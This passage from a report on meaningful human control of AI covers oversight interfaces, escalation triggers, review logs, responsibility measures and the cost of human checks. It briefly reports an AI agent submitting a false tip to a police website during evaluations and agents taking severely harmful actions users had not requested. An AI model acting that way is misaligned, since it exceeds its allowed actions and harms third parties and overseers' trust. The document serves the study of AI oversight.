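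Participants missed the silent defect in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. When they found it, they also spent a larger share of the time without typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Clicks and keystrokes could therefore be a misleading way for an interface to measure whether someone is overseeing the work.

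A visible failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty. Detection rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen the results of their first three tasks. The rise may be partly due to practice, but it suggests that overseers should find out what they have missed, as the tutors wanted to.

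### Does more information overload people?

Almost everything so far adds something to the screen, and a busy person cannot read it all. Puscas warns that explanations can overwhelm operators with detail and add to their workload in combat. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found much the same with an AI agent that browses the web and displays a long record of its plans, actions and screenshots. In one task, twelve employees of a technology company used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find a child's price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and trusted it anyway.

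The researchers then tried three shorter displays with twelve people, most of whom had taken part before. The displays were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a summary with clickable sources, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the list. They took nearly nine minutes per task with the list and about six and a half with the others. Each display came with different tasks, which may partly account for these differences. Several participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable, which may explain why the flowchart did badly.

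A third study, again with twelve people, tested a new interface built around requirements and assumptions. People found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than with the old display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn of an "illusion of accountability". A designer who measured only time and user confidence would have called the new interface a success.

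Overload is a real problem, but shortening the record does not solve it on its own. Whether people can check the answer seems to matter more. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, put the source documents next to each claim. About two-thirds of participants opened every document, and participants judged the AI's output well whichever type of explanation they received. However, they had time to read, which a ship's captain under attack would not have.

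A rough rule for choosing what to display by default is to include an item when

q × H > c

where q is the chance that it reveals a problem the person would otherwise miss, H is the harm this would prevent, and c is the cost of the attention it takes. The agent's guess at the child's price passes easily, while most of its screenshots fail and can stay one click away. Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, but the rule shows where the two kinds of control come apart: H depends on whose harm the designer counts. A notice about the school sports day next to the farmer's field fails the test if only missed weeds count, and belongs at the top of the screen if the children do.

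## What must the system architecture contain?

A notice about the school sports day helps the farmer only if he is looking at the screen and the drone stops when he tells it to. Both conditions depend on the system's architecture, which here means its components, the people and organisations around it, and the connections between them.

### Four properties and the components they imply

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties that engineers can try to build. In one of their two test cases, job applicants answer set questions on video, and hiring software scores their suitability from facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The software learned to do this from current employees' interviews and performance reviews. The employer sets a passing score, but neither the employer nor the applicants learn how the software calculates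 the scores.

The first property is a moral operational design domain. Engineers of automated cars already specify the roads, weather and traffic in which the automation should work. A moral version also specifies where the system *ought* to operate. For hiring software, a technical limit might be the languages it can transcribe, and a moral limit might be a ban on scoring faces. The architecture therefore needs a written statement of the limits and a mechanism to enforce them, like the flight envelope protection that stops a pilot from commanding a dangerous manoeuvre.

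Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider moral limits the hardest to enforce, because people disagree about them and cannot easily put them into numbers. They want people to be able to decide when the system should depart from its limits. A manager in a hurry could abuse that freedom, so each departure should at least require a name and a reason.

People and machines also need compatible representations of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in charge. If a driver believes the car is steering while its software leaves the steering to the driver, no one is steering the car. In hiring, an employer may take "teamwork" to mean helping colleagues, while the software has learned to associate it with a cheerful voice. The hiring system therefore needs a shared definition of teamwork and a test in which experienced interviewers and the software rate the same answers.

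A person's responsibility must match their ability and authority. The system architecture must therefore include a list of who may overrule or stop the system, and allow them enough working hours to do so. A hiring manager who approves every recommendation without examining it has only formal authority.

The last property is an explicit link between the AI's actions and people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Someone who sets the passing score should know that doing so rejects people, even though the software sends the letters. An investigator who starts from a rejected applicant should be able to trace the rejection back to the person who set the score and the decision they made, so the system must log human decisions as well as machine outputs.

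Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, which requires only that somebody has the proper understanding. The stricter version makes sense for a designer because investigators cannot directly inspect what a manager understood. They can use a log to check what information the manager had, though a log does not prove that the manager understood it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard all four properties as necessary but not sufficient, and they leave open how much of each is enough.

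### Control at several speeds

Control can be direct, as when a driver steers, or indirect, as when a government writes rules that soldiers apply years later. Flemisch and colleagues use military terms to divide it further by time scale. Tactical control is the most direct, operational control covers a limited area and period, usually without real-time feedback, and strategic control has the widest and longest scope. For the employer, a reviewer exercises tactical control by overruling a score today, the head of recruitment exercises operational control by changing the passing score for this month's vacancies, and the board exercises strategic control by deciding whether to use such software.

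Engineers who move between industries can misread the names for levels of control. In driving research, as Calvert describes it, the levels are strategic, tactical and operational, and "operational" means the one closest to direct control of the vehicle.

The bow-tie model connects these time scales. It takes its shape from a chemical-industry safety diagram with a hazardous event in the middle, its causes on the left and ways to limit its consequences on the right. Flemisch and colleagues put a critical situation in the middle and nest it in the layers described at the start of the report, from the single operator to the planet.

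Suppose the critical situation is that a poor microphone garbles a good applicant's answers and the software gives her a low score. The causes on the left of the diagram include the engineer's choice of transcription model, the employer's passing score and the laws on hiring. On the right are a reviewer who might notice the error, the applicant's chance to object and a regulator's investigation. Drawing the diagram can reveal that one side is empty. If the applicant cannot object and no reviewer sees her file, the employer is relying entirely on prevention. But its authors call the diagram a rough mind map, and it doesn't show how reliable any of these safeguards is.

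Flemisch and colleagues also concede that indirect control weakens with time and complexity, until most people would no longer call it control. So a rule that the board approved three years ago needs faster loops inside it, in which somebody checks whether it still works.

Gaube and colleagues assign these loops to three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, systemic oversight with patterns across many outputs, and compliance oversight with laws and contracts. In each layer, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. In their hiring example, a hiring manager checks individual applicants using a tool that warns of bad sound and transcription errors. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of particular groups, and compliance officers judge whether the problems others report concern fairness.

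Each layer is necessary because it shows things the others miss. If transcription is worse for applicants whose first language is not English, no single file will show the pattern. The technician can see it in the averages, but would not notice from them that one applicant gave a brilliant answer.

Adding overseers can leave problems unaddressed, though, because each may assume that another is dealing with them. Gaube and colleagues found this risk between two formally designated overseers when they filled in their template for the hiring system. Each kind of problem should therefore have one owner. In their example, Gaube and colleagues also instruct all overseers to intervene at their own discretion, and they mention the large number of applicants as a risk without calculating how many files the hiring manager can check.

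### Five patterns of control

Designers must also decide when people control the system and what exactly they control. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe five patterns for military systems:

- In *real-time control*, one person directs a machine as it acts, for example a small reconnaissance drone. The operator needs situation awareness, which here includes moral matters such as the privacy of the people below.
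- In *distributed real-time control*, a team shares the work. A Reaper drone has a pilot and a sensor operator, often supported by a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. Each may know only part of the situation, but together they need a complete picture.
- In *prior control*, people give precise instructions beforehand. A user of the Harpy, a weapon that searches for radars, specifies a radar signature, and the weapon then searches and attacks without further human input.
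- In *goal-based control*, people set a goal and the machine chooses the actions, so they must also understand how it turns goals into actions.
- In *human-machine teaming*, people and machines coordinate when they need to and otherwise work separately. This requires justified trust, which takes time to develop.

Prior control depends on what van Diggelen and colleagues call anticipatory awareness, the ability to imagine the morally important situations that might arise. In their example, someone plans a low drone flight over a village and routes it around the sacred buildings. If the drone then meets a funeral procession that the planner did not anticipate, meaningful control may be lost. The Harpy's designers reduced this problem by limiting its search to two hours, so its user does not have to predict anything beyond that.

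Van Diggelen and colleagues advise designers to have a compelling reason before moving down this list, because the later patterns need more sophisticated machines and make it harder to say who is responsible. Good reasons include speed, poor communications, a need for radio silence and scale. For the employer in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' scenario, the reason is scale. The employer gives the hiring software the goal of finding suitable people, and the software works out which features of a voice or an answer count towards that goal. This pattern requires the employer to understand the system, but the employer in the scenario does not.

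### From limits to review

Whichever pattern a designer chooses, the architecture must first let people limit what the system does. The NATO research group HFM-330 worked for four years to turn meaningful human control into system requirements, and Boardman and McNeish report some of its draft requirements. One requires a system to let trained people restrict its effects, for example by time, place or permitted action. Another requires it to give them "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and act. Each project must replace the bracketed words with something measurable. Until it does, a supplier could claim that one minute is sufficient, so choosing the figure is as much a moral decision as setting the requirement.

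An escalation trigger is a condition under which the system must involve a person. Calvert describes a proposal by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini to write such conditions as if-then rules. The "if" part covers a weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its task, and the "then" part specifies the human action required. A rule for hiring software might require a person to assess an applicant's answers if the software estimates that it transcribed more than a tenth of the words wrongly. Triggers work only for problems that the system can detect. If the software transcribes accented speech wrongly but with high confidence, no trigger will fire, so people also need to check some cases at random.

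When a trigger fires, authority has to pass to somebody, and it does not pass if the message sits unopened in an inbox. The system should therefore record when a reviewer accepts a file and offer the file to another reviewer if the first does not respond in time. It should also give the reviewer what they need to take over, such as the recording and the reason for the alert.

If nobody accepts, the system needs a safe fallback. Hiring software can simply stop, though applicants then have to wait. Air traffic control can't stop because, as Gaube and colleagues point out, aircraft in flight cannot be parked or paused. Its fallback has to keep aircraft apart while controllers work without the faulty tool. Boardman and McNeish mention that commanders can arrange a fallback beforehand through abort criteria and pre-programmed responses to specific situations. The people in the fallback plan also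 need practice, because reviewers who have spent a year approving scores may no longer be good at assessing applicants without them.

Records have to show who knew and decided what. For air traffic control, Gaube and colleagues suggest logs that nobody can alter and tools for replaying an incident. Such logs meet some of the legal record-keeping duties discussed earlier, but if a log contains only the operator's last click, an inquiry will focus on the operator, and a reviewer could become a moral crumple zone. The record should also show which version of the limits was in force, who approved it, what defects that person knew about, and how much time the manager decided to give reviewers.

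Finally, somebody must review the results and be able to change the limits. HFM-330's life cycle runs from design through testing, training and mission planning to execution and a debrief, and then repeats. Law, policy and organisational culture influence every stage. Boardman and McNeish stress that debriefs must continue throughout a system's life, particularly after engineers retrain a model or a commander uses it somewhere new. They also warn that people may control each system well and still lose control when several interact. For example, an employer could test its scoring software carefully and then connect it to another company's program that shortens the videos and might cut out the best answers.

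### A normative agenda for AI agents

An AI agent can act thousands of times between reviews, so most of these components have to be in place before it starts. Baum and colleagues propose that the person who delegates work to an agent (the principal) write a *normative agenda* for it. In their example of the research leader and her AI secretary, the agenda would contain four things: the purposes of the delegation, such as protecting her time for research; boundaries on the agent's actions, such as not sending out unpublished manuscripts; considerations for cases the rules do not settle, such as her duty to supervise students; and triggers for handing a decision back to her.

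Writing this down is useful only if it affects what the agent does. Baum and colleagues describe three complementary kinds of mechanism. Engineers can train the agent to respond to the reasons in the agenda, restrict what it can do within its decision process, and confine it from outside with monitors and limits on its network access. The principal then inspects the agent's record, revises the agenda and starts again. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should postpone using agents for high-risk work if the available technology cannot support this.

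The process can fail at four points. In a *specification failure*, the research leader forgets to mention her students. In a *translation failure*, she mentions them, but the system does not turn her words into an instruction the agent can use, or reduces them to a crude rule such as "accept every student". In a *compliance failure*, the agent acts against a usable instruction. In an *inspection failure*, nobody properly reads the record of what the agent did.

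These distinctions help identify who must answer for a failure. The principal answers for a poor agenda and careless inspection, and the provider answers for failures of translation and compliance. The provider may also be at fault for an inspection failure if the records are unreadable. The first three failures can look alike, since in each case students get polite refusals. One way to tell them apart is to add an explicit instruction about students and rerun the week in a simulation. If the refusals stop, the agenda was probably the problem.

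Inspection can be slow. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a wider set of unintended actions on real websites, and the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The review led to tighter limits, but about two months late. The delay probably did little harm because the tip ended up as spam. If detectives had believed it, they might have questioned an innocent person within days. The interval between inspections should therefore be shorter than the time a mistake needs to cause serious harm. Where that is impossible, the agent should not be able to take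 the action without approval.

Baum and colleagues hold that the principal has *strict moral answerability*, which means she owes an explanation for any harm that her role required her to guard against. As with strict liability, she owes it even if she was not at fault, such as when her agenda was good and she inspected the record conscientiously. She may be able to justify what happened by showing that the agenda was right, or excuse it by showing that she could not reasonably have known about the gap. She becomes open to blame only if she can do neither.

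The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people can answer only for what reflects their judgement, and that they need a chance to respond to the reasons against what they do. If nobody could foresee the harm, the research leader had no such chance. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that she had an earlier one, when she took precautions against that type of harm. The reply is convincing if she owes only an explanation, because she chose to delegate and can find out more than the person harmed. It would be a poor argument for punishing her. Her explanation may be worthless if the agent left no usable record, so strict answerability gives her a good reason to insist, before she starts, that the agent keep one.

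### A hiring system with three reviewers

Suppose an employer receives 1,200 applications a day and has three reviewers who each work seven hours. Together they have 21 hours, or 63 seconds per application if split equally. A reviewer can click "approve" in that time but can hardly watch a video interview. If a real review takes ten minutes, the three can review 126 applications a day, about one in ten.

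Suppose also that the software recommends 120 applicants a day for an interview and 1,080 for rejection. A manager will meet the 120, so mistakes about them are likely to come to light. Mistakes about the others will not, which is a good reason to spend all 126 reviews on proposed rejections. The two specifications might look like this:

| Efficiency alone | Meaningful control |
|---|---|
| The software predicts job performance at the lowest cost per hire. | It does the same, within written limits on what it may score and with an agreed definition of competence for each job. |
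| It scores every video that it can open. | It does not score faces or badly garbled speech. A person assesses those recordings, or the applicant answers in writing. |
| Reviewers read the 126 files just below the passing score, where another look is most likely to yield a good hire. | Reviewers read 60 files that triggers have flagged, 40 random ones, and 26 from applicants who have asked for a person. |
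| Reviewers can correct a score. | Reviewers can invite anyone, whatever the score, and can halt all rejections if they suspect a fault. |
| If too many files are waiting, the software decides without a review. | If too many files are waiting, the software holds the rejections until a reviewer is free. |
| If a component fails, the last working version carries on. | If a component fails, no rejections go out until a named person restarts the system. |
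| The log contains scores, costs and the later performance of new employees. | The log also shows who set each limit, what they knew, and what each reviewer saw and decided. |
| Engineers retrain the model when its predictions get worse. | The head of recruitment also examines wrongful rejections every week and changes the limits. |
| Nobody in particular answers for files that no one has read. | The head of recruitment answers for them and can stop the system. |

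Some items in the right-hand column would also appeal to an employer seeking efficiency. Random checks of rejected applicants reveal good candidates the company is losing, and scores based on garbled speech predict poorly. The log of who set the limits and the 26 reviews on request are harder to justify by cost per hire.

The allocation also has to work when many files have poor sound. If 8% do, the triggers will flag 96 files a day for 60 places, and after 20 working days 720 people will be waiting. The employer could make the triggers less sensitive so that they flag only 60, but then its staffing would determine how badly the software may mishear someone before a person listens. It would be fairer to let these applicants answer in writing or to invite them straight to an interview.

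Random checks protect later applicants better than current ones. If 2% of the proposed rejections are clear mistakes, there are about 22 a day. A random sample of 40 has a 55% chance of including at least one, and five days of samples have a 98% chance. By then the software will have proposed more than a hundred wrongful rejections, and most of those applicants will not have been in any sample. The employer therefore needs records that let it find other applicants affected by the same fault and reopen their files. If the fault went unnoticed for two months, as with the police tip, roughly 38,000 unread rejections would have gone out.

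That figure comes from the 954 people a day whom the software rejects without a review, which is the 1,200 applications minus the 120 interviews and 126 reviews. The reviewers cannot fairly answer for these rejections, because they never saw the files. The provider should answer if the software ignored its limits. Otherwise the head of recruitment owes each rejected applicant an explanation on request, since she approved the passing score and the plan for choosing the 126. Baum and colleagues restrict their account to a single principal, so it does not settle how she should share this duty with the board that set her budget. But she needs the authority to stop the software, or she will be accountable for more than she controls. If she cannot defend rejecting 954 people a day unread, or the law forbids it, the employer must accept fewer applications or employ 29 reviewers, enough to read all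 1,200.

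## Does designing for meaningful control cost performance?

The employer in the hiring example could have a person read every application, but it would need 29 reviewers instead of three. Writers on human control disagree about whether this kind of trade-off is unavoidable. Flemisch and colleagues, who see effectiveness and meaningful control as two aspects of the same thing, expect to achieve both if engineers cooperate with ethicists, lawyers and politicians. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar view from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who treats automation and human control as independent dimensions that can both be high.

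The opposing view is that meaningful control and performance compete for time and attention. A person who has to understand a case before deciding it takes longer than a machine, and cannot spend that time on other cases. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* describes a NATO report that emphasises balancing human judgement with autonomy, and people usually speak of balance when more of one thing means less of another.

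### When a second look helps

Whether a reviewer improves a machine's decisions depends on both of them. Let e be the machine's error rate, a the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and b the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. Her review reduces the number of errors when

e × a > (1 − e) × b

Suppose she corrects half the machine's errors and overturns 2% of its correct decisions. If the machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, she corrects 50 and adds 18, which leaves 68. If it makes only 20 errors, she corrects 10 and adds about 20, which leaves about 30. She is equally careful in both cases, but she makes the better machine's results worse. She breaks even when the machine's error rate is just under 4%.

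The coin view therefore tends to hold when the machine errs often, or when the reviewer has information the machine lacks, such as how a patient looks. Designers can widen this range, because a better interface and more time per case should raise a and lower b. Competition is more likely when the machine is very accurate, when the reviewer sees only what the machine displays, or when the delay itself does harm. The formula also gives all errors equal weight. If the reviewer corrects fatal mistakes and adds only short waits, her review may be worthwhile even if the machine errs in fewer than 4% of cases.

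Liu and Xu would give people more authority as the risk rises. An AI system could handle routine customer support by itself and propose decisions on moderate-risk matters under supervision, while people would make the final decisions in the use of surgical robots or autonomous weapons. People could then focus on the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. But if the purpose is safety, this works only if human final decisions make high-risk work safer, which stops being true once the machine is accurate enough.

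### Measuring a person's share in an outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to what a system does. They define the person's share as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the person and the machine together carry out. The Y terms are the automation's measurements, its analysis of them and the action it selects. H is Shannon's entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

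H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain event has an entropy of 0. The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows everything the automation did. Douer and Meyer attribute this remaining uncertainty to the person. A score of 0 means the automation's output completely determines the action, and a score of 1 means it gives no information about the action.

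For a system that only gives yes-or-no advice, Y, the formula shortens to H(Z | Y) / H(Z). Suppose a system advises an officer to fire in half of all cases and to hold fire in the other half, and she follows either kind of advice 95% of the time. She then fires in half of all cases, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know the advice, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

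Her score is therefore about 0.29. If she follows the advice 99% of the time, it is about 0.08, and if she always follows it, it is 0.

Better automation lowers the score of a rational person. Suppose half of the approaching aircraft are hostile, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the officer is right 80% of the time on her own. If the system is right only 70% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers, she should trust her own judgement, which gives her a score of about 0.96. If engineers raise the system's accuracy to 90%, she should follow it whenever the two disagree, so her score drops to 0 while accuracy rises from 80% to 90%.

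The drop is more gradual in Douer and Meyer's own model, where evidence comes in degrees. They measure how well the person and the automation can each tell targets from harmless objects. If both put the same value on each outcome, the person's score falls below 20% when the automation's ability is more than twice the person's, and is close to zero when it is more than three times the person's.

The officer could raise her score by reversing the system's advice at random. If she reverses 5% of the advice from the 90% system without looking at the aircraft, she scores 0.29 and accuracy falls to 86%. A colleague who reverses the same number of decisions, but only when the system is wrong, also scores 0.29 and raises accuracy to 95%. An officer who tosses a coin would get the maximum score of 1, and one who always does the opposite of what the system advises would get 0. The score therefore measures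 a certain kind of influence, but not whether the person understood anything. A designer could reach a required minimum score by making the automation worse.

Douer and Meyer claim only that meaningful control requires *some* causal responsibility, not that a high responsibility score is enough. A low score is most useful as a warning that an operator who officially makes the decision may be in a moral crumple zone. Douer and Meyer also find that, leaving time aside, a person in the loop and a person on the loop can have the same score, because both combine the same information and can overrule the machine.

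Their results for people whose values differ from the designers' are more relevant to moral reasons. Even when the automation was three times as good at telling targets from harmless objects, the person's score rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50% if her threshold for firing was more than ten times higher or lower than the automation's. An officer who gives civilian deaths much more weight than the designers did would rationally overrule the system more often. Her caution would reduce performance by the designers' cost function but improve it by her own. Some disputes about whether human control reduces performance are therefore disputes about what counts as good performance.

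The model assumes that the system's behaviour is stable and, in the weapons example, that the person knows exactly how good the automation is. A bigger limitation for design is that the model counts everything people have built into the machine as the machine's contribution. A commander who set the system's firing threshold yesterday may have determined most of today's outcomes, while the officer at the screen scores close to zero. Someone may still be responsible for those outcomes, so her low score is a good reason to examine the commander's decision.

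### Do people still add accuracy?

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate, as we would expect from the inequality above. The AI systems in those experiments are now old, so the averages are mainly of historical interest.

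The interface can also determine the result. In the experiment with law school logic questions, people who saw only the AI's answers would have done better by copying them, but those who also saw its explanations scored higher than the AI. This favours the coin view, but the AI was wrong on four questions out of ten, and a more accurate one would leave people fewer mistakes to correct.

People now add almost nothing to some routine checks. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares users' decisions on these requests with an automated check that blocks risky commands. The company hired 1,053 testers and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Once per session, the permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected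 it in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Only six of the commands the testers rejected would have passed the automated check, so adding the testers would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The company also does not report how often the testers or the check blocked harmless commands, so the two cannot be fully compared. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people are bad at checking a stream of routine requests, but much weaker evidence about someone who has to make one serious decision a day.

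Data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severely harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### Reasons that do not depend on better results

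Where people no longer improve the results, keeping them involved requires a justification other than performance. One possible justification is that people should keep authority over the system's goals. Li and colleagues argue that an AI system can serve human purposes only if people or their institutions authorise and revise its goals, even if machines do all the routine checking.

They support this partly by arguing that a monitor that reads only a system's own record may be unable to detect whether the system has drifted from its goal, much as the robot arm could not detect a bystander from its position sensor. In their example, a reference in a bibliography looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so somebody has to search the literature. This shows that a monitor sometimes needs outside information, but another program could do the search. The claim that *people* must set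 the goals rests on the moral idea that the people a system is meant to serve, or their representatives, should decide its purpose. That idea is a good reason to have a person approve the goals, but hardly a reason to have one approve every command.

Accountability may be another reason to accept worse performance, but how much worse depends on how a designer provides it. Suppose emergency department software misjudges 2% of patients, and having a nurse review every ranking raises this to 3%. Families want somebody who can explain a bad decision, but few would accept ten more misjudged patients in every thousand to get that. The hospital could instead have a named doctor approve the software's limits, study its mistakes and answer families' questions, while the nurse intervenes only when she notices something the software cannot detect. Mistakes about loans or jobs are usually less harmful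 and easier to reverse, so a slightly less accurate process may be acceptable there if it gives people a hearing.

A hospital might also want its nurses to keep making some decisions so that they can take over if the software fails. This is still an argument about performance, but performance over years rather than on an average day, and tests under normal conditions would not reveal the benefit.

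Douer and Meyer think that designers will eventually have to choose between fully autonomous systems and limits on automation. They warn that a person kept in the loop with a highly capable machine may be there only to satisfy a regulation. This is a real danger for someone who approves individual decisions, but less so for the doctor who sets the software's limits and can withdraw it, because her decisions affect every patient even if she never looks at a ranking.

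### What it costs to ask

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Most commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. Plans may be wrong more often than commands. Still, together with the experiment, the figures suggest that a designer who can ask users only a few questions should ask about the plan.

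Frequent questions can also lead people to give up control. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run certain shell commands without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another Anthropic analysis, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. They may be saving their attention for when it's needed, but they can interrupt only if they notice a problem.

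Asking users too seldom also wastes time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use AI agents that worked through a task by themselves and showed the result at the end. Seven were dissatisfied with this. When the result was wrong, people usually went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from there.

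Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to ask. Suppose the user has verified the first i steps and the agent will next ask after step j. The expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = c + p × T*(j) + Σ P(m) × [d + f + r + T*(m − 1)]

Here c is the time the user needs to check the result so far, and p is the probability that all steps since the last check are right. P(m) is the probability that the first mistake is at step m, and the sum runs over every step from i + 1 to j. The times d, f and r are for finding the mistake, explaining the correction and redoing the work. T*(k) is the shortest expected time from a verified step k to the end. The program works backwards from the last step and, for each possible starting point, chooses the next checkpoint that gives the lowest T.

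They then tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checkpoints chosen by the model, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when the mistake came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the checkpoints.

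This is good evidence that more human control can also be more efficient. But the agent made a mistake in every trial used for the comparison, and in the model, agents complete only about a third of such tasks without a mistake. With a more reliable agent, the checkpoints would save less time and might waste it.

The model also measures only the user's time. Payments and emails often come at the end of a task, where an extra check is least likely to save time, but mistakes in them may be hard to undo. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future systems might always ask before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. A designer who wanted only to save the user's time would omit some of those questions.

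A designer can instead start from an acceptable risk. If every step is right with a probability of at least p, given that the earlier ones were, then L steps in a row are all right with a probability of at least p to the power of L. Li and colleagues use this to calculate the largest number of steps between checks that still meets a target probability τ:

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With p at 95% and a target of 50%, the agent may take 13 steps between checks. A target of 90% would allow only two steps, or 105 if each step were 99.9% reliable. Better agents therefore need fewer checks to maintain a given level of safety. The formula cannot determine the target, and the person who chooses it may not be the one who suffers if the agent goes wrong.

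### Who should bear the delay?

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish the person or institution that delegates a task to an AI system from the people its actions affect. Affected people may never have agreed to the delegation, so Zhu and Cai want them to have separate ways to learn what happened, object, and obtain a remedy.

The same distinction helps decide who should bear the burden of slower decisions. If an agent might put the wrong groceries in its user's basket, the user bears the risk and can decide how much checking is worth her time. If mistakes would mainly harm other people, those who profit from the automation should normally pay to prevent them. In the hiring example, the software holds back rejections when too many files are waiting for review. This protects applicants from being rejected before a reviewer has read their files, but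 it also makes them wait, so the employer should pay for enough reviewers to keep the wait short.

Shifting the burden to an organisation doesn't always spare the people the control is supposed to protect. If a nurse spends ten more minutes on one patient, others wait longer unless the hospital hires more staff, and a hospital that can't afford to may treat fewer patients. In air defence, waiting endangers the ship's crew, while firing early endangers any passengers on the approaching aircraft. The crew accepted some risk by serving on a warship, which is a reason to let them bear more of it than the passengers, but not to make them wait until they can no longer defend themselves.

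People can sometimes avoid the delay by exercising control beforehand. *Meaningful human command* considers whether they can authorise a system's future actions through a contract made in advance, particularly when operations run faster than people can follow. Hours before any attack, a captain might study a map of the air routes and authorise the ship's gun to fire by itself only at objects flying just above the sea and faster than any airliner. The gun can then fire at an incoming missile without waiting for him. This works as long as he has foreseen the relevant situations, the system can reliably recognise the limits he set, and conditions have not changed since.

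Flemisch and colleagues are less sure about relying on geographic limits. They think it is always good to make a conscious and informed decision to confine a weapon to a certain area, but they see a possible deadlock if the law requires meaningful control as well as effective control. A boundary can make a weapon's effects more predictable without making the weapon respond to a fishing boat that strays into the area.

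Limits set in advance also reduce performance, because they sometimes stop a system from doing something useful. Anthropic's automated check never approves sending code or secrets outside the user's environment, so a user with a good reason to send them must switch to another mode or send them personally. Anna, the farmer who leaves her drone in the shed when it is foggy, spends no time on approvals while she is spraying, but she loses spraying time on foggy days.
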